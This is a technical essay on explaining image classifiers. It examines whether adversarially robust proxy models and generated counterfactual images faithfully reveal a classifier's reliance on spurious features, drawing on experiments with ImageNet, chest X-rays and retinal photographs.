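
A robust proxy can explain an ordinary classifier only as far as the two rely on the same features. Adversarial training is meant to change which features a model relies on, so some mismatch is almost certain. An engineer needs to know which of her classifier's features the proxy lacks and which it exaggerates.

### Accuracy from features nobody can see

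Ilyas and colleagues tested how well a network can classify images using non-robust features alone. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a new class at random for each image. They then used an adversarial attack to alter each image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that an ordinary network put it in the new class. Finally, they relabelled each image with its new class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "ship" and trucks labelled "frog".

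They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data.

The attack may have added faint traces of visible features from the new class, which could explain a little of this accuracy. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Every image of a class got the same new label, so every dog might be labeled "cat". A network that learned only what dogs look like would fit the training set perfectly, then call every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The trained network got 43.7% right, so it had learned invisible features even though the visible ones were enough to fit the training data. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy in the two experiments was 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for training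 on the original data.

They also ran the reverse experiment. For each training image, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until a robust network gave it the same last-layer values as the training image. The new images kept the features the robust network uses and, roughly speaking, made the others useless for predicting the label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way did well both on normal photographs and under attack. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the trained network was still accurate on normal photographs but had almost no resistance to attack.

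Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model, because a faithful explanation would have to include patterns that nobody can see. They add that methods which impose extra preferences to make explanations readable hide features the model uses. In the example of the toy classifier with the visible mark and the invisible pattern, the readability penalty hid the pattern.

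This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiments. They show that invisible features are enough for reasonable accuracy and that ordinary training picks them up, but not how much a normally trained network relies on them to classify a particular image. An explanation can also be faithful without being complete. For example, "Adding the tag changes the answer on 80% of untagged X-rays" is meaningful to a radiologist and can be true whatever else the classifier uses. An incomplete explanation can be enough for an engineer looking for a visible shortcut. But if the shortcut is a faint noise pattern from one hospital's scanner, she will probably never see it in a readable picture, and a robust proxy has been trained to ignore it.

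### Where the two kinds of model disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a lightly protected robust one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs:

| | Robust model right | Robust model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary model right** | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| **Ordinary model wrong** | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The robust model made 14,789 errors, and the ordinary model got 34% of those photographs right. If an engineer studied the robust model's errors to learn about the ordinary one, about a third of them would be errors the ordinary model doesn't make. The share rises to 46% with a more strongly protected ResNet-50, trained against attacks of the same size as those used to train the proxy in Singla and Feizi's study. Barlow avoids this problem because it uses the inspected model's own errors. Two ordinary networks would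 also disagree on some photographs, so these percentages overstate the effect of adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether fine detail explained the disagreements by filtering it out. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the photographs that only it had got right. A milder filter raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 0% to 31.8% on the photographs that only the robust model had got right. They conclude that fine detail can mislead an ordinary model.

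That may be true, but they had selected the photographs in the second group because the ordinary model got them all wrong, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of the photographs out of this group and about as many others into it. We would expect this if many of the photographs were borderline cases for the ordinary model.

In another experiment, they combined the fine detail from photographs that the ordinary model had misclassified with the broad shapes of other photographs. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of pairs. This matters for copy/paste tests, which assume that a feature keeps its effect when someone moves it to a new image. If fine detail affects the model only in its original setting, the model can pass the test even though the detail caused the error.

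Some attacks may not exploit a learned feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use predictive but invisible features from those that exploit "irregular blind spots of a particular model instance". Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for this possibility. An explanation based on a blind spot would describe an accidental flaw in one trained network, which there is little reason to expect in another.

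### Why adversarial training can favour a spurious feature

A robust proxy may also rely on visible spurious features more than the ordinary model does. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show how this can happen in linear regression, where a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features. The true output is

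$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{*}\rangle + W,$$

where $X$ holds the features, $\theta^{*}$ the true weights and $W$ random noise. *Core* features have non-zero true weights. Spurious features have true weights of zero, but they correlate with the core ones.

An attacker may shift the input by any $\delta$ whose size is at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack pushes the prediction further in the direction in which it is already wrong, so the worst squared error for weights $\theta$ is

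$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(Y - \langle X+\delta, \theta\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle| + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p}+\tfrac{1}{q}=1.$$

Here $p$ sets how we measure the size of the attack, and $q$ is the matching measure for the weights. If the features and noise follow normal distributions, the average works out as

$$L(\theta) = \sigma_\theta^2 + 2c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_\theta\|\theta\|_q + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80,$$

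$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{*})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{*}) + \sigma_w^2,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of the noise. This is their theorem with the terms multiplied out. The first term, $\sigma_\theta^2$, is the ordinary loss. The other two grow with the size of the weights, so adversarial training may accept a less accurate model if its weights are smaller.

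Suppose a model predicts the severity of arthritis from the size of a bone spur and the brightness of a hospital tag. Both features have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The true weights are $(1, 0)$ because only the spur matters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The attacker can change the input by at most $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, or ordinary length, so the size of the weights is also measured in that norm.

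| Weights (spur, tag) | Ordinary loss | Length of the weights | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the true weights | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.340 |
| (0.93, 0), the best without the tag | 0.015 | 0.93 | 0.322 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 | 0.82 | 0.302 |

For the third row, the weights differ from the true ones by $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The two changes largely cancel because the features usually rise and fall together:

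$$\sigma_\theta^2 = 0.04 + 0.04 - 2(0.8)(0.04) + 0.01 = 0.026.$$

The ordinary loss is still 2.6 times as high as with the true weights, so ordinary training would not favor using the tag. Adversarial training would, because using the tag lowers the adversarial loss from 0.322 to 0.302. The adversarial loss is lowest, at about 0.292, when the weights are close to $(0.8, 0.15)$.

Moayeri and colleagues explain this by how the attacker uses the budget. If the model uses only the spur, the attacker can use the whole budget to change the spur. The tag is a worse predictor in principle, but the attacker leaves it unchanged, so it becomes worth using. If the model used only the tag, the spur would become worth using for the same reason. The model therefore ends up using both, and relies more on the tag as the budget grows.

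The argument depends on the kind of attack. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which limits the change to each feature separately, the attacker can alter the tag without changing the spur any less. The attack's effect then depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 for both $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.2)$. With the same budget of 0.5, using the tag raises the adversarial loss from 0.340 to 0.405, and the best model gives the tag no weight.

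That changes if the tag varies on a much larger scale than the spur. If the tag's values were five times as large, a weight of 0.04 would have the same effect on the prediction as 0.2 did before. The $\ell_\infty$ loss would then be 0.310, below the 0.322 of the best model without the tag. Hospital tags are bright and some signs of disease are faint, so adversarial training of either kind could plausibly make a knee classifier rely more on the tag.

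Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theorem. It treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, but an object's colour, for example, can't be separated from the object. It also describes the goal of adversarial training rather than what training achieves with a finite set of images. The theorem shows that the incentive exists, but experiments are needed to measure how much it affects real networks.

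### Tests on twenty robust networks

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 robust networks, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Half were ResNet-18s and half were ResNet-50s, and each group of ten covered five attack budgets. One test used images that place an object from one photograph on the background of another. The background comes from a photograph of the same class in one version and of a random class in the other. If accuracy is lower with the random-class backgrounds, the network was using the background to classify the image.

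Accuracy fell more than it did for ordinary networks in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models but in only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models. The $\ell_2$ ResNet-50 trained with the largest budget tested lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training with that budget had already reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy from 75.8% to 56.1%.

A second test used photographs of land birds and water birds. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, on images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background, and then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models had a larger accuracy gap than the ordinary network of the same design.

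Robust models are generally less accurate, and that alone might make them rely on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two more sets of images. Noise and blur, which damage an object and its background alike, reduced the robust models' accuracy roughly in proportion to their accuracy on normal images. Photographs of household objects in unusual settings reduced it by more. This difference supports their explanation, although the photographs also show objects from odd angles, which could be hard for robust models for other reasons.

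They also planted a spurious feature by tinting CIFAR-10 images red or green according to their class. When the tint predicted the class more reliably, ordinary training produced networks that were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the tint too. So a spurious feature can make a network harder to fool, which is the incentive the theorem describes.

The results for $\ell_\infty$ models are much less consistent. In a wider version of ResNet-50, some depended on backgrounds less than the ordinary network did, which Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain. An engineer choosing a proxy should therefore check which attacks it was trained against. Singla and Feizi used an $\ell_2$ model, the kind with the strongest evidence of extra background reliance.

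*Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses heatmaps and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that robust models respond mainly to whole objects, while ordinary models respond to narrow textures and background cues. It also argues that attacks made on robust models tend to fool other models because many models share the features involved.

The two findings may be compatible. A robust model could ignore fine textures and rely more on anything large and visible, including the object and the background. Where the findings conflict, the background swaps are better evidence because they show how changing the background affects the model's answer.

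### Do faults found in a robust model carry over?

Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50 by adding noise to the spurious and core regions of images. In 34 of the 93 classes with at least one spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core region did.

This was a fairly easy standard to meet. A class could qualify on the comparison between its most influential spurious region and its least influential core region, yet 59 of the 93 classes did not. Three of those had no core region to compare, because crowd workers had judged all five of their features spurious. In the others, the ordinary network may still have relied on the spurious feature to a lesser degree. If an engineer had reported a serious fault in all 93 classes, this test would have supported only about a third of those reports.

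Classes with the same accuracy on the original photographs also differed greatly in how much accuracy they lost when noise was added to the spurious regions. An ordinary network recognised every test photograph of triumphal arches and ostriches. With heavy noise on the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

The photographs of empty bird feeders are more convincing evidence that faults can carry over, but it is hard to work out how often they do. To find clear examples, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at 625 photographs for each class that the robust network had put in that class. They kept those that three ordinary networks put in the same class and that did not show the object, which left between 77 and 179 per class. They excluded the rest either because an ordinary network classified them differently or because they did show the object,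 so we can't calculate a rate of transfer from these numbers.

They also collected 30 photographs without using any model to choose them, ten each of bird feeders, canal scenes and American flags. Their robust network labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the canal scenes "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". Running several ordinary networks on the same photographs would give a fairer estimate, though from a small sample.

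Their robust network averaged only 0.630, where 1 is the best possible score, partly because it was used to choose the photographs. But the robust network from Singla and Feizi's study was not used to choose them, and it averaged only 0.651. The lowest average among ordinary networks trained on the same data was 0.748. This fits the claim that adversarial training increases reliance on visible spurious features, although more accurate networks also tended to score better.

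A repair designed for the robust network helped the ordinary ResNet-50 only slightly. To transfer the repair to another network, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for the direction in that network's last layer that varied most closely with each spurious feature across the class's training photographs. They then prevented that direction from raising the class's score. The average rose from 0.630 to 0.763 for the robust network, but only from 0.851 to 0.860 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary network had less of a fault to repair, and the matching direction may also have poorly described the features it was using.

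A proxy can also miss faults because of how people search it. Singla and Feizi's method had reported no spurious feature for 46 of the 100 classes in Neuhaus and colleagues' final collection, including hummingbirds. Yet when Neuhaus and colleagues tested Singla and Feizi's own robust network, it also responded to bird feeders. The method missed this fault because it did not show up among the five features examined for each class.

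*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) reports a test that researchers could adapt to measure transfer directly. The test combines crops from six photographs into one image. The network assigns none of the photographs to the target class, but the crops are chosen so that together they should suggest it. An ordinary ResNet-50 assigned the combined image to the target class for 71.0% of classes, and a robust one did so for 42.9%. To test the robust network as a proxy for the ordinary one, a researcher could choose crops using the robust network and show the combined image to the ordinary one, then do the reverse. The two results would help separate faults that only the proxy has from faults that only the ordinary network has.

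On the evidence so far, a proxy can miss a fault if the deployed model relies on a pattern that adversarial training removes. It can also show a fault that the deployed model largely lacks, if adversarial training has made the proxy depend on a background that the deployed model barely uses.

### Using a proxy only for suggestions

An engineer who uses a robust proxy can argue that she only needs it for ideas about what to test, so it doesn't have to be a faithful copy of her own classifier. If she tests for bird feeders because of the proxy and finds that her classifier ignores them, she has lost an hour but reported nothing false. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat robust models as a "lens" for analysis, not as a source of correct answers.

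This is a good answer to the problem of invented faults. A proxy that exaggerates visible shortcuts may even make them easier to notice. If Moayeri and colleagues are right, a robust knee classifier might rely on the hospital tag more than the ordinary one does, so the tag would be more prominent in its pictures.

The advantage is mostly confined to images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that in other data, robust features need not match patterns people can perceive, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful.

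With images, the ordinary model itself may also be able to produce clearer heatmaps. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, argue that heatmaps of robust models look sharp because of the shape of the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where the answer changes. A robust model has smoother boundaries, so the gradient at an image points in much the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary. In an ordinary model, the two directions may differ.

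Their method therefore uses several attacks to find the closest image that the ordinary model classifies differently, then adds up the gradients along the line from that image back to the original. This produces a heatmap for the ordinary model itself, without using a proxy.

Wang and colleagues judge these heatmaps partly by how well they fit boxes that people have drawn around the object, and on that measure the heatmaps beat those from earlier methods. But if a classifier relies on the background, a faithful heatmap should fall outside the box, so this comparison can favor a method that hides the fault an engineer is looking for. A better test would use a model deliberately trained to rely on a known shortcut.

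Testing a robust proxy's suggestions on the deployed model lets the engineer discard false leads, but it doesn't reveal faults that the proxy misses. She doesn't know which features adversarial training removed from the proxy, so even if she tests every suggestion and finds no fault, her classifier may still have faults that depend on those features.

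## Do generated counterfactual images show the classifier's reasons or the generator's habits?

A robust proxy gives an engineer features from another model, and a generator goes further by drawing the image she examines to find her classifier's reasons. Suppose she asks what would change her knee classifier's answer from "arthritis" to "healthy", and the generator produces a clean, realistic X-ray. Some of the differences between this X-ray and the original come from the classifier, and others come from the generator. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that such methods explain one black box with another.

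### Editing with a GAN

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, adapted a type of GAN with two generators to explain a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One generator turns normal X-rays into pneumonia ones, and the other does the reverse. Both learn by reducing a sum of four penalties:

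$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cycle}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{identity}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}.$$

The adversarial loss is high when the discriminators can tell the generated images from real ones. The cycle penalty is high when translating an image and then back again fails to restore the original. The identity penalty discourages a generator from changing an image that already belongs to its target class. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}$ involves the classifier. It is the squared difference between the classifier's output and complete certainty in the target class.

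When Mertes and colleagues left that last penalty out, the edited images changed the classifier's answer 37.75% of the time. With it, they changed the answer 94.68% of the time. The generators without it had learned from the same X-rays how the two classes differ, so a picture of the difference between healthy and ill lungs is often not an explanation of this classifier. (Some of those pictures may also just have been poor.)

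The extra flips don't show what the classifier responded to. The edits visibly add or clear cloudiness in the lungs, but none of the four penalties stops a generator from also adding a faint pattern that changes the classifier's output, as long as the discriminators don't detect it.

StylEx ties the generator more closely to the classifier. According to *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025), it trains a new GAN for each classifier, then adjusts the GAN's internal style settings to see which ones change the classifier's answer. A GAN trained this way is presumably more likely to draw features that affect the answer. But training one for every classifier takes a lot of computation, and a person still has to look at each setting's effect and name it.

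### Editing with a diffusion model

To edit a photograph with a diffusion model, the software adds noise and lets the model remove it in small steps, while the classifier steers each step towards the target class. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, write the direction of a step as

$$\nabla_x \log p_\eta(x \mid c) = \underbrace{\nabla_x \log p(x)}_{\text{generator}} + \eta\, \underbrace{\nabla_x \log p(c \mid x)}_{\text{classifier}}.$$

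The generator's term points towards images like those in its training data. The classifier's term points towards images that the classifier more confidently assigns to the target class $c$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of this term. Methods for explaining classifiers usually add another term that keeps the edit close to the original photograph.

The generator also affects the result outside this equation, because it redraws whatever detail the noise destroyed. In DiME, a method from *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022), it also produces the images given to the classifier. Most classifiers were trained only on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. DiME therefore has the diffusion model clean the picture at every step and uses the classifier's gradient on the clean version. One edit requires about 1,800 runs of the diffusion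 model.

Cleaning the noisy images before applying the classifier made a large difference. Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on a small random set of celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, where it changed the classifier's answer 97.9% of the time. A version that applied the classifier directly to the noisy images changed the answer only 19.7% of the time. When the diffusion model added and removed noise with no guidance from the classifier, its redrawing alone changed the answer for 8.6% of the photographs.

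Adversarial counterfactual explanations (ACE), a later method by the same three researchers, runs an attack through a diffusion filter that removes fine patterns. Farid and colleagues' method works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder then fills in the fine detail. Both methods favour changes a person can see, so their edits are less likely to show, for example, that a knee classifier is responding to the noise of one hospital's scanner.

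### One smiling face, three different classifiers

A generator can mislead an engineer in three ways. It can *omit* a real cause because it can't draw it, *add* an irrelevant change because it usually accompanies the cause, or *substitute* a familiar feature for an invisible cue. A small example shows how all three follow from the guidance equation.

Suppose faces vary in four features: how much the person smiles, how young they look, a faint pixel pattern left by the editing software of a studio where people usually smile, and a photo agency's watermark. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of these features in the generator's training photographs, and let $w$ be the weights that the classifier gives them. If the features follow a normal distribution and we start from an average face, the generator's term is $-\Sigma^{-1}x$ and the classifier's term is $\eta w$. They balance when

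$$x = \eta\, \Sigma\, w.$$

So the edit is not the classifier's weights, but those weights multiplied by the correlations in the generator's training data.

Now give the generator some invented statistics. Smiling and looking young both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The faint pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and correlates at 0.8 with smiling and 0.4 with looking young. The watermark never appears in the generator's training photographs, so its variance is 0. Three classifiers each answer "smiling" when their score reaches 1:

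| What the classifier relies on | Change in smile | Change in youthfulness | Change in faint pattern | Change in watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (weight 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Faint pattern (weight 10) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Smile (weight 1) and watermark (weight 3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |

An engineer would see nearly the same picture in each row, a face that smiles more and looks younger. In the top row, the classifier gives age no weight, so the younger look is the generator's addition. In the middle row, the smile is a substitute for a pattern she can't see, and the classifier would ignore the smile alone. In the bottom row, the generator omitted the watermark, although the watermark influences the classifier three times as strongly as the smile.

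Every edit changes its classifier's output, so she would have to change one feature at a time to tell the three cases apart. If she keeps the smile but restores the person's original age, the top classifier still outputs "smiling". If she paints only the smile onto the original face, the middle classifier doesn't output "smiling". The watermark is harder to test for, because she can't see anything in the picture that would lead her to try it.

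A stronger penalty on distance from the original would weaken the generator's associations, so the top edit would change the person's age less. But the middle edit would consist increasingly of the invisible pattern, making it more like an ordinary adversarial example, and the watermark would still be missing.

Real generators are far more complicated than a covariance matrix, but they also learn such associations. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) edit faces with a ready-made GAN and note that changing one attribute also changes others. They consider this realistic because the edits preserve how attributes occur together. That is reasonable if the goal is to show what a balder person would probably look like. However, they also use the edits to calculate how often an attribute is *necessary*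 for the classifier's answer, meaning how often the answer would change without it. If making a face balder also makes it older, the score for baldness includes whatever effect age has on the classifier.

Additions can occur even without a separate generator. In their study of block animals, Sixt and colleagues used a classifier that can run backwards to generate its own counterfactuals. Using another network, they measured an average change of 0.045 in the background, compared with 0.440 in the animal's colour. Although the background change was small, 21 participants mentioned noticing it, and 12 of them decided that the background affected the classifier's output.

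### Borrowing a robust model's gradient

The classifier's own gradient often isn't enough to produce a visible edit. When Augustin and colleagues guided a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier, the image barely changed, much as in an adversarial attack. They therefore added a robust model, whose gradient they adjust at each step, as little as necessary, to bring it within a fixed angle $\alpha$ of the ordinary classifier's gradient. They call this *cone projection* because the permitted directions form a cone around the ordinary classifier's gradient.

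As long as $\alpha$ is below 90°, a small enough step in the projected direction raises the ordinary classifier's confidence in the target class. The edit is therefore tied to the classifier the engineer wants to explain. But it helps to split the direction into parts. Let $\hat{v}$ be the direction of the ordinary gradient. If the robust gradient starts outside the cone and isn't too far from it, the projected direction is

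$$d = \cos\alpha\; \hat{v} + \sin\alpha\; \hat{u},$$

where $\hat{u}$ comes from the robust model and is at right angles to $\hat{v}$. For a cone of 30°, the two parts have sizes 0.87 and 0.50. Moving at right angles to a gradient doesn't change the output to a first approximation, so the whole immediate effect on the ordinary classifier comes from $\hat{v}$. That is the direction which, used alone, gave almost invisible edits. The part that makes the edit readable may come mostly from $\hat{u}$.

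This argument applies only to a single small step. Over a full edit, a smile that the robust model introduced may grow large enough to affect the ordinary classifier too.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a test of this method on a random classifier. An explanation of a classifier that has learned nothing should look like nonsense. The classifier's gradients towards the target class were meaningless, but the robust model still supplied meaningful directions through the cone. Guided backpropagation failed in much the same way when researchers reset a network's upper layers.

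Farid and colleagues also conclude that the robust model confounds the edits, and they replace it with a filter. Their diffusion model can draw images of a named class, so it has its own direction for making an image look more like that class. They compare this direction with the classifier's gradient in each patch of the image, and set the gradient to zero wherever the angle between the two is too large.

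Unlike the cone, this filter doesn't add another model's direction to the classifier's gradient, but it can still hide one of the classifier's reasons. It removes disagreement between the classifier and the diffusion model as noise, even though a classifier that relies on a shortcut will disagree with an accurate model of the disease about that shortcut. Suppose the classifier uses hospital tags to detect arthritis, but the diffusion model learned what arthritis looks like from X-rays without tags. In the corner where a tag would go, the diffusion model's direction for "arthritis" has nothing to do with letters, so the filter would probably discard the part of the classifier's gradient that reveals the shortcut.

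*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also works without a robust model. It uses visual explanation methods to choose which region to change, then combines a pruned version of the classifier's gradient with a diffusion model. If the visual explanation marks the wrong region, the edit will also be in the wrong place.

### What the usual measures reward

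Researchers have several ways of scoring these edits, and few of them test what the classifier relies on. Jeanneret and colleagues used the following ones for DiME:

| Measure | What it compares | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | The classifier's answers before and after the edit | The edit changes the answer |
| Fréchet inception distance | The edited images with real photographs, as groups | The edits look real |
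| Face verification accuracy | The edited face with the original, using a face-recognition network | It still looks like the same person |
| Mean number of attributes changed | Attributes before and after, as judged by another classifier | The edit changes little else |
| Correlation Difference | Changes in attributes with correlations between labels in the dataset | The edits follow the data |

Only the flip rate involves the classifier under inspection, and an invisible attack would also score well on it.

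Jeanneret and colleagues introduced Correlation Difference because they saw a problem with counting changed attributes. If a smile classifier really does rely on other attributes, a method that reveals this will change more of them and get a worse count than a method that edits only the mouth. So they compare two correlations for every attribute $a$. One, $c_{qa}$, is the correlation between that attribute's label and the target label $q$ in the dataset. The other, $c^{M}_{qa}$, measures how consistently the method $M$ changes the two together. The score adds up the gaps:

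$$CD = \sum_a \big|c_{qa} - c^{M}_{qa}\big|.$$

Lower scores are better, but the classifier under inspection may not have learned the dataset's correlations. Suppose smiling and looking young correlate at 0.5 in the labels, and the classifier doesn't use age. A faithful method would leave age alone, which would add 0.5 to its score. A method that changes age only because its generator tends to, with a correlation of 0.5, would add nothing to its score. On that attribute, the misleading edits get the better score. Testing the classifier would require replacing $c_{qa}$ with a measurement of how much the classifier's output changes when someone alters only age.

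The results also suggest that more realistic images aren't necessarily more informative. DiME's images looked far more real than those from an older method, DiVE, tuned to a similar flip rate, with a Fréchet distance for smiles of 3.17 against 36.8 (lower is again better). But as measured by Correlation Difference, they revealed hardly any more about correlated attributes, scoring 2.30 against DiVE's 2.36.

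*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that existing methods concentrate on image quality or small changes and neglect, among other things, fidelity to the classifier.

A generator can make good edits without a classifier. The method in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) learns from two sets of images, such as healthy people and patients, which factors the sets share and which are particular to one of them, then swaps only the particular ones. On three medical datasets, He and Gori report better counterfactual images than existing methods produce. They consider it an advantage that a classifier's shortcuts have less influence on the result. That helps a doctor who wants to see what a disease looks like, but an engineer looking for a shortcut would lose the evidence she needs. The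 results also mean that a realistic edit with the right medical features can't count as evidence about any particular classifier.

### Retinas that doctors took for real

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, tested how realistic edited images look to experts. They used a diffusion model to edit photographs of the back of the eye, adding or removing signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers tried to pick the edited image from sets of three. They picked correctly 36.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With older edits made without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists picked correctly 90.4% of the time.

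Five ophthalmologists then graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended label for 81% of the real ones and 78% of the edited ones, which is not a significant difference. The sample was favourable because the researchers had chosen edited images that more than five people had already taken for real.

These results are good evidence that the pictures are realistic and that doctors recognise the disease in them. What we can learn about the classifier from them depends on what guided the edits. Ilanchezian and colleagues used two classifiers, combining them by cone projection, which projects a robust classifier's gradient onto a cone around an ordinary one's. When they used the ordinary classifier alone to add disease to a healthy retina, the lesions were hardly noticeable. Convincing lesions appeared only when they also used the robust classifier,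 which was less accurate (74.35% balanced accuracy, against 80.67% for the ordinary one).

The ordinary classifier may well rely on those lesions. It could also have learned something about the camera, and the method might still have drawn convincing lesions, because the diffusion model and the robust classifier both steer images towards them. The doctors could not have told the difference. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use such images to check classifiers for shortcuts such as hospital logos, but their study didn't test this.

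Generated counterfactual images can also leave out features seen in real cases. When retinal images were edited towards the two most advanced stages of a five-stage classifier, they usually showed only a few scattered haemorrhages, without the large bleeds or laser scars of real cases. The researchers cite the scarcity of such images and settings that favour small changes, and suggest that the classifiers may not have learned some of the missing features. Only 480 of the classifiers' 46,921 training images, about 1%, showed these stages, so the omissions could come from either the generator or the classifier.

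The ordinary classifier gave those edits a probability below 0.25 for the advanced stages. If it relied only on scattered haemorrhages, the probability should have been high, so it probably responds to something the edits lacked. More generally, if an edit fails to produce the intended classification, the edited image is missing at least part of what the classifier responds to. A successful edit is less informative, because it may have worked through a change nobody can see.

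Edits to cross-sectional scans of the retina were also incomplete. When the diffusion model turned badly diseased scans into healthy ones, it filled in the cavities but left the layers at the wrong thickness. Ophthalmologists picked out 66.7% of the scans edited to look healthy. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may have been unable to reshape the tissue, or that a change in texture may have been enough to change the classifier's answer.

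### What people learn from the edits

In the pneumonia study, Mertes and colleagues asked 118 people, most with no experience in health care, to predict the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays. Each person could move a slider to blend the X-ray into either its counterfactual or one of two kinds of heatmap. Those with counterfactuals predicted much more accurately, by about 1.5 standard deviations, and were more satisfied with the explanations.

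The task may have been easier than it looks because a successful counterfactual always moves away from the classifier's current answer. If the slider makes the lungs cloudier, a participant can infer that the classifier answered "normal" without knowing what it relies on. The heatmaps gave no such clue because the researchers had removed the negative values to avoid confusing people.

Participants also described what they thought the classifier relied on, and those with counterfactuals again scored higher. They received full credit for mentioning cloudiness in the pneumonia X-rays and clarity in the healthy ones. Mertes and colleagues treated these as the right answers because the dataset's label for the ill patients is "Lung Opacity", but they didn't test whether the classifier relied on opacity. If it had used a scanner mark that tends to appear on ill patients' X-rays, participants would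 still have received full credit for describing cloudiness and clarity, and none for noticing the mark.

Sixt and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how their classifier responded to each attribute, and in their study counterfactuals did not significantly outperform a plain grid of images. Together, the two studies suggest that counterfactuals are easier to use than heatmaps, but this doesn't show that they are worth the effort of making them.

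### Doing without a generator

*Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that outside encoders can bias an explanation and that generative methods often produce unfaithful explanations. Several recent methods avoid generating a new image, but each involves a trade-off.

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) starts from an image that the classifier got wrong. It estimates which small regions contributed most to the error, then modifies them using images that the classifier got right. The replacement material comes from real photographs, so no generator has to synthesize it. But the results depend on the reference images. If all the correctly classified "arthritis" X-rays carry a hospital tag, comparing against them may reveal the tag. The method also requires a misclassified image, so an engineer whose classifier makes no mistakes on her test set can't use that set to find a starting point.

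Baia and Cavallaro explain a classifier's decision with words instead of an edited picture. Their method applies to a classifier that uses a photograph's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the image's content, to decide whether the photograph is private. Language models describe the photograph and reduce the description to short tags, such as "woman" or "license". The method then runs a quick test, subtracting a tag's direction from the embedding and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

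However, the method can't identify anything that the description left out, so it would miss a faint pattern or an overlooked watermark. It also doesn't isolate one feature completely. When Baia and Cavallaro subtracted "baby" from an image, the image also became less similar to "one year old". That overlap is harmless, but the same thing could happen with two concepts that merely tend to appear together. The method also edits an embedding, so it doesn't apply directly to a classifier that takes in pixels.

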